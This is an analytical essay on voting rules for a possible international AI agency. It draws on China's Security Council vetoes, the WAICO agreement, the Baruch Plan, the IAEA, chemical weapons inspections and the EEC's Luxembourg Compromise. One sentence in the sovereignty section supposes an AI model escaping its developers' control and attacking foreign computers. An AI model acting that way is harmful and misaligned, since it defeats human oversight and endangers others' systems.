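The Chinese government does not appear to have said which voting rule it would want in an AI agency that could inspect data centres or halt training runs. Its past behaviour gives some clues. It has used its veto in the Security Council since the 1970s, but has also joined several bodies that can outvote it. In July 2026 it founded an AI organisation in which it has one vote, like every other member.

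### Twenty-one vetoes

The People's Republic has cast 21 vetoes since it took over China's seat from the government in Taiwan in October 1971. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library lists 19 of them up to September 2025, and the other two came in 2026. SCProcedure's count is one higher because it includes an amendment that China and the Soviet Union defeated together in September 1972. The United States has cast more than 90 vetoes since 1971.

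| Subject | Years | Chinese vetoes | Cast with Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission of Bangladesh | 1972 | 1 | No |
| UN missions in Guatemala and Macedonia | 1997, 1999 | 2 | No |
| Myanmar and Zimbabwe | 2007, 2008 | 2 | Yes |
| Syria | 2011–20 | 10 | Yes |
| Venezuela | 2019 | 1 | Yes |
| North Korea | 2022 | 1 | Yes |
| Israeli-Palestinian conflict | 2023, 2024 | 2 | Yes |
| Strait of Hormuz and sanctions on Iran | 2026 | 2 | Yes |

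China cast only three of the 21 alone, the last of them in February 1999. (It also vetoed Kurt Waldheim repeatedly in 1981, but in private votes that the list leaves out.)

Bangladesh had broken away from Pakistan, a Chinese ally, with the help of the Indian army. China argued that Bangladesh should not join the UN until Indian troops had withdrawn and Pakistani prisoners of war had gone home. The veto delayed Bangladesh's entry by two years. Pakistan recognised the new state in February 1974, and the UN admitted it that September.

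China's next two vetoes concerned countries that recognised Taiwan. In January 1997 it vetoed a Council plan to send 155 military observers to Guatemala to monitor the end of the country's civil war. Guatemala had supported Taiwan's campaign for a UN seat and had invited Taiwan's representative to the signing of the peace accords. China's ambassador argued that Guatemala could not harm China's sovereignty and still expect its help with peacekeeping. Ten days later, after talks between the two governments, China voted for the mission.

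Macedonia recognised Taiwan in January 1999. The following month China vetoed extending the mandate of the UN force stationed there to keep the wars in Yugoslavia from spreading. Its ambassador's stated reason was that Macedonia was stable and other regions needed the money more. Four weeks later NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, and hundreds of thousands of refugees from Kosovo crossed into Macedonia.

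Taiwan's status would almost certainly come up in an AI agency too, because an agency that tracked advanced chips would need access to Taiwanese factories. Negotiators have found compromises before. Taiwan belongs to the WTO as a "separate customs territory", and the IAEA inspects Taiwan's reactors although Taiwan is not a member. China would not need a veto to keep Taiwan from joining as a state, since the treaty could limit membership to UN member states.

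### What China means by sovereignty

In January 2007 China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution that called on Myanmar's military government to free political prisoners and stop attacking ethnic minorities. China's ambassador said that these issues were mainly the internal affairs of a sovereign state and did not threaten peace in the region. He made much the same argument in July 2008 against sanctions on Robert Mugabe's government, which had won an election in Zimbabwe by violence.

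China was less rigid over Libya in early 2011. It voted to refer the country to the International Criminal Court, and in March it abstained when the Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO's bombing then helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and Chinese officials complained that NATO had gone beyond what the Council had allowed. That October China and Russia cast the first of their ten joint vetoes on Syria. China's ambassador said that any further Council action should comply with the principle of non-interference in internal affairs.

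The first veto of 2026 was also partly about force. During the US and Israeli war against Iran, Bahrain proposed a draft resolution encouraging states to coordinate the defence of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, including by escorting merchant vessels. Eleven members voted for it on 7 April. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council fails to adopt draft resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026), the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the draft ignored the root causes of the conflict and would send "an extremely wrong message" while Washington was threatening Iran. He added that the Council "should not rush to vote" when members had serious concerns, a principle that, if applied generally, would turn majority rule into something close to consensus.

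These explanations combine three claims: that other states must respect China's claim to Taiwan, that a government's treatment of its own people is its own business unless it endangers other countries, and that outsiders should not use force to weaken or remove a government. China has made exceptions, as over Libya. It also voted for repeated rounds of sanctions on North Korea before vetoing a new round in May 2022.

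China could use the second claim against an AI agency by calling a training run in Hangzhou an internal affair. But its argument over Myanmar rested partly on the absence of any threat to other countries. A training run would be hard to describe as purely internal if the model could escape its developers' control and attack computers abroad.

### Abstention

Russia has cast 42 vetoes since 2000, 24 of them without China, which usually abstained. China abstained, for example, when Russia alone vetoed a draft on sanctions in Yemen in February 2018 and when it vetoed one on Syria that April (Security Council Report, *The Security Council Veto*, 2018).

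China seems reluctant to be the only country blocking a decision. If only the United States and China had vetoes in an AI agency, Russia could not join China in vetoing a decision, so China might use its veto less than its Security Council record suggests. It might also prefer an agency that works by consensus, where members can often drop a proposal in private before anyone has to vote against it.

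### How much the veto record can show

The United Nations gave the veto to the Chinese government of 1945, and the People's Republic inherited it with the seat rather than bargaining for it. China's record therefore shows how it uses a veto once it has one, but gives no direct evidence that it would refuse to join a body without one.

Nearly all of the 21 vetoes also concerned what the UN might do in other countries, and none blocked a measure against China itself. In March 1979, after China invaded Vietnam, the Council did vote on a draft resolution calling on all parties to stop fighting and withdraw to their own countries, but the Soviet Union, Vietnam's ally, vetoed it. The agency's main targets would include Chinese companies, so China's loss from being outvoted, *L* in the simple model of joining, could be much larger than at the UN.

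The dispute over the panel of experts on Iran comes closer to an agency's work. China vetoed the panel's renewal in September 2026. It and Russia had earlier rejected eight candidates whom the UN Secretariat proposed for the panel, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). An American representative said that this was part of a wider effort to weaken panels whose reports could implicate Council members. She was hardly neutral, but China clearly cares who does the monitoring.

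### Where others can outvote China

China joined the WTO in 2001, after about 15 years of negotiation, and accepted that it could not block rulings against it. In 2014 it lost a case over its limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and it abolished the export quotas the next year. The gain from membership, *B*, was large because China wanted secure access to foreign markets, and the possible loss from any one ruling was limited.

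China's record under the law of the sea shows how it reacts when a ruling affects its territorial claims. China joined the UN convention in 1996 and accepted its provisions for compulsory arbitration. In 2006 it used an opt-out to exclude disputes over sea boundaries, historic title and military activities. The Philippines brought a case anyway in 2013 over Chinese claims in the South China Sea, and China refused to take part. The tribunal decided that the opt-out did not cover most of the case, and in July 2016 it ruled that China's claim to historic rights over much of the sea had no legal basis. China declared the award null and void but stayed in the convention.

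This history shows that an ordinary opt-out is a weaker substitute for a veto than it seems. China had opted out, but the arbitrators read the opt-out more narrowly than China did. In an AI treaty, China would probably want either to decide for itself when an opt-out applied or to give international judges no role.

China has also bargained over inspections without asking for a veto. An inspection under the nuclear test-ban treaty needs 30 votes, which was a compromise. The United States wanted inspections to be easier to approve, while China wanted a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. China signed the treaty but has not ratified it.

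The two development banks China helped to found in the 2010s have different voting rules. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, China holds just over a quarter of the votes, and the most important decisions need three quarters, so it has a de facto veto. Chinese officials said the veto followed from the formula for allocating votes and that they had not sought it. In the New Development Bank, the five founding members (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) started with equal votes, and none of them can block a decision alone.

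### China's proposals on AI

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, China calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. China says all countries, whatever their size or political system, should have an equal right to develop AI. It also objects to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, an obvious reference to American limits on chip exports. China supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, but the Initiative does not specify a voting rule for it.

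Premier Li Qiang presented a more detailed plan in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xinhua published the full text as *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan's thirteen points include testing for risks, sharing information about threats and planning for emergencies, but not compute limits or international inspectors. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) lists the plan's principles as benefiting the people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation.

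At the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, China's Fu Cong called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Regulatory frameworks could be national or international, so this does not commit China to an international agency. But it leaves more room for one than the position of the United States, which opposed a global regulator outright at the same meeting.

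### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 Li also proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine states, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). By August it had 38 founders, none of them in the G7 or the European Union. India has not joined either.

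Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement. Anna Sytnik (2026), a Russian specialist who advises on the BRICS group of emerging economies, summarised it in the newspaper Kommersant under the title *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The intellectual majority"):

- **Organs.** WAICO has a council of all the members and a secretariat.
- **Voting.** Each member has one vote. The council tries to decide by consensus and, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority.
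- **Scope.** WAICO deals only with civilian uses of AI.
- **Disputes.** Members settle them by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration.
- **Money.** Members pay yearly contributions. With the council's approval, WAICO can also take donations from governments, companies and individuals, and the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share.

China has no veto under these rules. If all 38 founders voted, 26 could adopt a decision over China's objection, and China would need 12 allies to block it. Sytnik's summary does not mention a rule for amendments, which matters because two thirds of the members might one day want to give WAICO new powers.

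China hosts the headquarters in Shanghai, keeps the official copy of the agreement and receives other states' notices of acceptance. These duties carry no extra votes. China's advantage is likely to come from money and technology. Sytnik notes that China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and a weather-warning system for 30 of them. She also notes that the agreement does not require the chair to rotate between regions and creates no permanent body of independent experts, so members may depend on the secretariat for advice.

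WAICO is still being set up. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily, and the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that China was the first state to do so. Klerk.ru, a Russian news site for accountants, reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so it may have confused the two.

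WAICO's powers are modest. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, help AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a body for communications regulators in former Soviet states. Of the agency's possible decisions, WAICO covers technical standards, the first row, but none of the more intrusive ones.

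Guey and colleagues compared WAICO's design with 14 other AI bodies and documents in June 2026, before the signing. They scored each on its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, minus its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the EU's AI Act −2. Only WAICO and China's 2023 Initiative both scored well above 1 and had membership open to every state. The scores depend on the researchers' own coding, and WAICO's is based on statements of purpose, which tend to be broader than laws. Still, the result fits the agreement that followed, in which states vote as equals and there is no means of enforcement.

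### Would China demand a veto?

China might insist on a formal veto, or it might ask for equal votes, decisions by consensus and weak inspection powers. WAICO is evidence for the second possibility, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

China was recruiting members for WAICO, and many developing countries would have hesitated to join a body in which it held a veto. If an agency needed China, the other members would have to recruit it, and China could ask for more. WAICO also cannot do China much harm, so in the model of joining, both *p*, its chance of being outvoted on something vital, and *L* are low. An agency that could halt a training run could do China more harm, especially if the United States and its allies held most of the votes.

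China's position would therefore depend heavily on which countries joined. In the General Assembly's vote on the UN's scientific panel on AI, only Paraguay sided with the United States. If most UN members joined an agency and each had one vote, China could often expect to be on the winning side, and equal voting might suit it better than a veto for both countries. OpenAI has proposed using the network of safety institutes, which does not include China, as a base for the agency. If the agency grew out of that network, China could often expect to be outvoted, and a veto would look much more necessary.

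China could probably demand a veto without embarrassing itself in front of the developing countries it claims to represent. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said that China portrays itself as speaking up for those being left behind. China has made similar claims for decades while holding a veto in the Security Council, and few developing countries have broken with it over that.

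China would probably reject a veto for the United States alone, whatever it thought of equal voting. The majority could then override China but not its rival, which would also contradict the principle of equality in the 2023 Initiative. So even if China did not ask for a veto first, it might demand one because the United States had done so.

If neither country had a veto, China would most likely start by trying to limit what the agency could do. It could propose requiring the host government's consent for inspections, consultation for disputes and consensus for major decisions. The consent requirement would protect China's data centres as well as a veto would, but it would also protect every other member's. Neither country could then inspect a suspicious training run in the other without its consent, though China might accept that to keep American inspectors out.

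China might also care more about chips than about votes. At the 2026 conference in Shanghai, Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* interprets as a rebuke of American policy. At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for fair and affordable access to computing power for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Looser export controls would raise *B* for China in a way that no voting rule could, much as market access did when China joined the WTO. But they would also help Chinese developers catch up, so the American government might prefer to give China a veto.

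## Have great powers joined technology agencies without a veto?

The United States and the Soviet Union joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Neither the IAEA nor the convention gives any state a veto. But the Soviet Union had rejected a 1946 American plan for a much stronger atomic agency, under which no country could have vetoed punishment for breaking the rules.

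### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. That January the General Assembly set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Security Council's eleven members and Canada, to propose controls. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the Commission, presented the American plan on 14 June. The text of his speech, Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), describes an International Atomic Development Authority that would:

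- own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security
- license and inspect all other atomic work
- have the sole right to research atomic explosives, so that its staff would know what a secret bomb programme looked like

The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

Baruch wanted severe penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any permanent member could have vetoed them. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. His main reason was that a government might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, which left little time for debate. He added that he was concerned with the veto only in atomic matters.

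Baruch himself added the clause removing the veto. He took most of the plan from the State Department's Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which had avoided the subject, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. President Truman endorsed Baruch's version on 20 June with "all the provisions which are in it", as a press conference transcript from the Truman Library (1946) shows. China also supported removing the veto, even though it would have lost its own over atomic matters (The Press, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, 1946). In private, many delegates called the clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*.

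The United States would also have lost its veto over punishment, but it would have given up little, because most UN members were on its side in 1946. In the simple model of joining, its chance of being outvoted on something vital (*p*) was close to zero, while the Soviet Union could expect to lose almost every vote.

### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty to ban atomic weapons. The table follows the summaries of both plans in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode's possible lessons for AI.

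| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Existing bombs | The United States keeps them until the controls work | Every country destroys its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Control | The Authority runs all dangerous plants | Two UN committees exchange information and check compliance |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the Security Council veto intact |
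| Main risk to the other side | The Soviet Union reveals its resources while the United States is still armed | The United States disarms before anyone can inspect Soviet territory |

The Soviet position softened that autumn. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose inspection altogether. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive, reports that on 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. At the end of December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

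On 14 February 1947, Gromyko argued in the UN Security Council that the plan put off a ban on atomic weapons indefinitely and aimed to secure an American monopoly (*Hundred and sixth meeting*, 1947). He also said that dropping the veto would violate the Charter and would assume from the start that the great powers were the most likely to cheat. But he agreed that violators must be punished, and he accepted that the inspection body could decide some matters by majority. Warren Austin, the American delegate, replied that this seemed to reduce the dispute to a question of law, but the two sides still disagreed about when the United States would disarm. Still, the Soviet Union was now defending a veto over sanctions rather than over every step of an inspection.

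The deadlock became formal on 22 June 1948, when the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's reports that a majority of the Council had supported. Canada then proposed simply sending the reports to the General Assembly. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *Three hundred and twenty-fifth meeting* (1948), the Syrian chair called the proposal procedural and Gromyko called it substantive. Gromyko could have tried the double veto, but he said he would not put the Council through that procedure again and abstained. The resolution passed with nine votes. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

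### Did the veto clause sink the plan?

Some prominent Americans thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the veto. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, even by declaring war, and a veto at the UN would not stop them. Zaidi and Dafoe agree and call the veto "strategically irrelevant".

This seems slightly too strong. A veto could not have prevented a war, but the Soviet government had good reason to care about a vote to punish it, because that vote would have given an American attack UN authority and might have obliged other countries to help.

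But the order of the steps mattered more. The Authority would have surveyed the world's uranium early on, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States still had its bombs and factories. Wallace said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to show both at once. Once the United States had this information, it could have abandoned the process and lost little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

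A compromise on the veto alone would not have been enough. Even if Baruch had given way on it, the Soviet Union would still have had to admit foreign inspectors and stop its bomb programme while the United States remained armed. If he had instead agreed that the United States would disarm first, it would have given up its bombs with no way to check what the Soviet Union was doing, and the Senate would surely have refused.

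Perhaps no compromise would have succeeded. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American government was negotiating mainly for propaganda by the middle of 1946. They conclude that several causes would each have been enough to make the plan fail. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That was certainly part of it, but the Soviet Union was also being asked to give up sovereignty first. The episode is therefore weak evidence for premise 2 of the argument for a veto, that neither the United States nor China will join a body that can outvote it on vital matters.

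An AI treaty could also contain a hidden veto. If American developers were ahead, and the treaty required both countries to declare their data centres in the first year but did not cap training until the third, the United States could learn where China's compute was and then leave before the cap took effect. Giving both countries a formal veto would not fix this, but requiring similar concessions from both at each step might. Zaidi and Dafoe think that a fair bargain would have been easier to find in 1946 if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. The United States and China are much closer in AI than those two countries were in atomic weapons.

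AI looks harder in other ways. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear activity is easier to verify. They also argue that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, whereas the strategic value of AI has no obvious ceiling. If they are right, *L*, the loss from being outvoted, could be larger for AI than for the bomb.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

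Signore Galilei's blog post on the Baruch Plan and AI, *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly. The IAEA, which President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953, took the partial approach. The Soviet Union at first wanted the nuclear powers to promise, before any talks on the agency, not to use their weapons, but it later dropped this condition.

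According to Forethought, a Board of Governors, which now has 35 members, runs the IAEA and makes most decisions by simple majority, though it needs a two-thirds majority to choose a director general. Great powers have lost votes on the Board. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the finding and remained members after it passed.

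They can accept being outvoted because IAEA membership requires little of them. A member must pay its share of the budget, but joining does not in itself open its nuclear plants to inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, but it exempts the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. These five have volunteered some civilian plants for inspection, but each decides which ones. The Board therefore mostly votes on other countries' nuclear programmes, and *L* is small for the five.

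The great powers have other protections as well:

- **Seats.** The IAEA's founding treaty names no permanent members of the Board. Instead, the outgoing Board reserves seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and in practice these always include the five.
- **The Security Council.** The Board can cut off the IAEA's own help to a violator and report it to the Council, but only the Council can impose sanctions, and there the five have vetoes.
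- **Withdrawal.** When the US Senate approved membership in 1957, it added that the United States would leave if other members amended the treaty in a way that the Senate rejected.

The United States came close to leaving the IAEA over a dispute about Israel. In September 1982 the agency's General Conference, where every member has a vote, narrowly rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The American delegation walked out, and the United States stopped taking part and withheld money. It returned in early 1983, after assurances that Israel was still a full member. The United States had no veto over the decision, but it paid about a quarter of the budget, so the other members could not easily do without it.

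Some other technology bodies are less useful as counter-examples because they gave great powers a way to block some decisions. The United States, China and Russia all belong to ITER, an international project to develop fusion power. Its votes are weighted, and the European Union has about 45% of them. But Forethought notes that ITER's members must agree unanimously on the budget, the director general, new members and amendments, so every member has a veto on these matters. The United States led Intelsat, a satellite organisation, from 1964 and had a large enough share of the votes to block important decisions.

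### The chemical weapons body

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better test because it holds the great powers to the same rules as everyone else. Every member must declare and destroy its chemical weapons and let inspectors watch. When the Convention took effect in 1997, Russia and the United States had the world's two largest stockpiles.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. Its Executive Council has 41 members, and if they cannot reach consensus, substantive decisions need two thirds of all the members, or 28 votes. The Convention has a different rule for challenge inspections, in which one member demands a search of a site in another at short notice:

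1. A member sends its request to the Executive Council and the director general.
2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. This takes three quarters of all the members, or 31 votes.
3. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.
4. If fewer than 31 members vote to stop it, the inspection goes ahead.

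This rule reverses the default outcome, much as negative consensus does at the WTO. If both the accuser and the accused sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them do not oppose it. The rule also keeps a state from judging its own case, since the accused government has no vote.

The United States, Russia and China accepted this because they gave up little that they wanted and each gained something. In 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons. The Convention obliged Japan to destroy the large numbers of chemical shells it had left in China during the Second World War. American chemical companies supported the Convention partly because it restricts trade with countries that stay out. The benefit of membership (*B*)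 was therefore clear, and the burden of the treaty's own duties (*C*) was fairly low.

Challenge inspections are also less intrusive than they sound. The host can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them inside the site's perimeter. It can then cover equipment or negotiate over which rooms they enter, to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The United States went further in 1998 with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether a great power would submit to one.

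### Influence without votes

Randall Stone, a political scientist, offers a general explanation of why powerful countries accept rules that give them few formal votes. His *Controlling Institutions* (2011) argues that international organisations have formal rules, which govern ordinary business and give smaller states a real say, and informal rules, which let the most powerful state step in when an issue matters a great deal to it. The other members tolerate this because they want that state to stay, and it usually holds back because constant interference would drive them away. Stone's evidence comes mainly from the IMF, the WTO and the European Union. At the IMF, for example, he found that borrowers important to the United States tended to get loans with fewer conditions.

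The removal of the OPCW's first director general, José Bustani of Brazil, shows how informal influence can work in an arms-control body. In 2002 American officials accused him of mismanagement and sought to remove him. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Convention, which might have weakened the American case for war. When the United States could not get two thirds of the Executive Council to act against him, it called a special conference of all members and threatened to withhold its contribution, more than a fifth of the budget. The conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

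The United States got its way, but it had to persuade other governments in public and could have failed. A veto over the appointment would have been easier to use, but would not have let the United States remove a director already in office.

Information can matter as much as money. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general showed the Board American satellite photographs that suggested North Korea was hiding nuclear waste, and the Board demanded access to the sites. The agency had no satellites of its own, and a government that supplies such evidence can choose when to withhold it.

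Informal influence is less reliable than a veto because it depends on other countries' goodwill or need. Other OPCW members outvoted Russia in 2018 over chemical attacks in Syria, and in November 2023 Russia lost the Executive Council seat it had held since it joined. It still has not left the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Which substitutes would work for AI?

At the IAEA, the most important substitute for a veto was exempting the great powers from the main duties. That exemption would defeat the purpose of an AI agency meant to regulate American and Chinese developers. An agency modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty could inspect data centres in Brazil and Indonesia while the largest training runs went unchecked in Texas and Hangzhou. The United States and China might like such an agency, but other countries would have little reason to join. The nuclear treaty at least offered them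 help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament.

The chemical weapons model, with equal duties for all, is closer to what an AI agency would need. It would work best for something that neither government wants anyone to have, such as a publicly available AI model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. It would be much harder to apply to compute limits, because both governments want more capable AI, much as the Soviet Union wanted the bomb in 1946.

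The drafters could easily guarantee both countries a seat on the agency's board. A seat gives a government information, a chance to speak and time to find allies, but other members can still outvote that government.

Both countries would have a good deal of informal influence, because the agency would probably depend on them for much of its budget and for people who understand the most advanced models. But Stone's account works best when one state is dominant. If the director quietly excused an American company, China would object and expect the same favour for its own companies. The agency might then be lenient with both, or lose the trust of both. A government also can't show its legislature an informal understanding when it asks for approval to join.

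The treaty could leave penalties to the Security Council, where the United States and China already have vetoes. The agency would decide by majority whether a developer had broken the rules, and the Council would decide on any penalty. This resembles the position Gromyko had reached by February 1947, and the treaty would not need a new veto. However, Russia, Britain and France could also block penalties. And if the agency itself could order a developer to halt a training run, neither the United States nor China could veto that order.

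Finally, a country could leave the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Under a similar clause in an AI treaty, a government that lost a vote on halting a training run would have to stop it for three months, which could be a serious delay in a close race, or break the treaty. If the treaty suspended the halt order as soon as the government gave notice, the right to leave would work much like a veto, except that a government that used it would lose access to its rival's data centres.

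## Can a veto be confined to vital interests?

A treaty could give the United States and China a veto only where their vital interests were at stake, and let the agency decide everything else by majority vote. The main precedent comes from the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union. In January 1966 France claimed a veto over decisions that affected "very important interests". Nobody defined the phrase, and for years afterwards members seldom outvoted one another on anything.

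### France's empty chair

The EEC began in 1958 with six members. Its executive, the European Commission, proposed laws, and ministers from the six governments adopted them in the Council of Ministers. The founding treaty required unanimity on many subjects at first, but a "qualified majority" was to be enough from 1 January 1966. CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)*, from an online archive on European integration, lists the votes: France, West Germany and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A qualified majority was 12 of the 17, so the other five members, with 13 votes between them, could outvote France.

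President Charles de Gaulle thought this an unacceptable loss of sovereignty. His government also feared that a majority might undo the common agricultural policy, which France had struggled to get the others to accept. On 1 July 1965, after talks on paying for that policy broke down, France recalled its representative and stopped attending the Council. It wanted to amend the treaty, but the other five members refused.

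The boycott, known as the empty chair crisis, lasted about seven months. It ended in Luxembourg on 29 January 1966 with a short text, which Hansard (1974), the record of the British Parliament, reprints. It has four points:

1. If a majority could decide a matter but a member's very important interests are at stake, the Council will try to find a solution that everyone can accept "within a reasonable time".
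2. France considers that in such cases the discussion must continue until all agree.
3. The six governments disagree about what should happen if they cannot reach full agreement.
4. This disagreement does not prevent the EEC from resuming its work.

The Luxembourg Compromise therefore did little to settle the dispute over the veto. France claimed one, the other five members did not accept the claim, and the treaty stayed as it was. Van Middelaar's *Spanning the river* (2008) describes the outcome as a draw that all six could call a victory.

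France had demanded a legal right to a veto, but it ended its boycott without getting one. This is some evidence against premise 3 of the argument for a veto, that nothing else removes the risk of being outvoted. But France was already a member and gained a great deal from the farm policy. It could also guess that the other members would not risk a second boycott by outvoting it.

### From a claim to a habit

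The text did not define a very important interest or say who would settle disputes about one, so each government judged for itself. Francis Pym, the British foreign secretary, said in a 1982 debate (Hansard, *European Community*) that the other governments had tacitly accepted the French view. He said that when a member declared that important interests were at stake, the Council kept talking and did not vote.

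Governments rarely had to make the declaration. The political scientist Anthony Teasdale, quoted in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* (Golub and Ovádek, 2024), estimated that governments had formally used the veto perhaps ten times in fifteen years. But he thought that hundreds of proposals had died because one member objected on routine grounds. In 1983 the trade magazine Commercial Motor complained in *Voting and vetoing* that transport ministers had not confined the veto to vital interests. Ministers had a reason to tolerate one another's objections, because any of them might be in the minority next time.

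At a summit in Paris in December 1974, EEC leaders renounced the practice of making every decision depend on unanimous consent, "whatever their respective positions" on the 1966 Luxembourg Compromise. Some governments had also wanted to define vital interests, or to list subjects on which nobody could insist on unanimity, but the leaders did neither. Within a week Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, assured Parliament that the practice regarding the compromise had not changed.

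### Britain in 1982, Germany in 1985

Britain joined the EEC in 1973, after its government had told the public that members could block decisions that went against their important interests. In the spring of 1982, it refused to approve that year's farm prices until it had a refund of part of its budget contribution. Peter Walker, the agriculture minister, told Parliament that the new prices would cost Britain about £120 million a year, according to Hansard (1982). He also said that he agreed with substantial parts of the farm package.

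On 18 May the Belgian minister in the chair called a vote anyway. Seven members adopted the prices, while Britain, Denmark and Greece protested and refused to take part. *Not dead yet* (Reestman and Beukers, 2017) explains that France and Ireland would not support Britain because its real interest was the budget, not the prices.

Their choice decided the outcome. The ten members had 63 votes under the voting weights in Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote* (1999), and a qualified majority was five-sevenths of these, or 45. The seven had exactly 45, so the prices would have failed if Ireland, which had three votes, had also refused to vote. A government that claimed a vital interest could block a decision only if enough others also refused to vote.

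Britain stayed in the EEC and obeyed the decision. Walker told Parliament that the prices had become law, and he would not promise to withhold British payments. Britain had lost a vote on something it called vital, but the loss was modest, and a week later it accepted a refund of £490 million for 1982.

One member of Parliament asked Walker whether a new definition could separate what was essential to a country from what was convenient to its government. Walker replied that it would be difficult to find words that covered everything, and that the EEC had until then accepted each government's own view.

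West Germany had always opposed the veto on principle. But in June 1985 it used the veto to stop a 1.8% cut in cereal prices (Hansard, 1985). The ministers could not agree, so on 19 June the Commission decided to apply the cut on its own authority, as a precaution until they did (Hansard, 1985). It later extended the measure to more cereals.

Germany had blocked the decision but not the price cut, because the Commission controlled what happened when no decision was made. An AI agency's director could get around a veto in the same way, by using a new test of models "provisionally" after China had vetoed it. China would want the treaty to forbid this, while the other members might want it allowed.

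### Majority voting returns

The Single European Act expanded majority voting in 1987. By 1988, a qualified majority could pass over 80% of newly proposed directives, which are EEC laws that members must write into their national law. Ministers still settled most matters by consensus, but an isolated minister now had more reason to compromise because the others might call a vote.

Reestman and Beukers argue that the informal veto remained available in rare cases. If one of a group of members that included France and Britain claimed a vital interest, the others would help it block a decision even if they had no objection themselves. In 1999 France and Britain supported Spain in this way over air safety.

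The group did not accept every claim of a vital interest. In June 2014 David Cameron, the British prime minister, was about to lose a vote on making Jean-Claude Juncker president of the Commission and explored whether he could invoke one. François Hollande, the French president, replied that the choice did not determine a country's future and so did not justify a veto.

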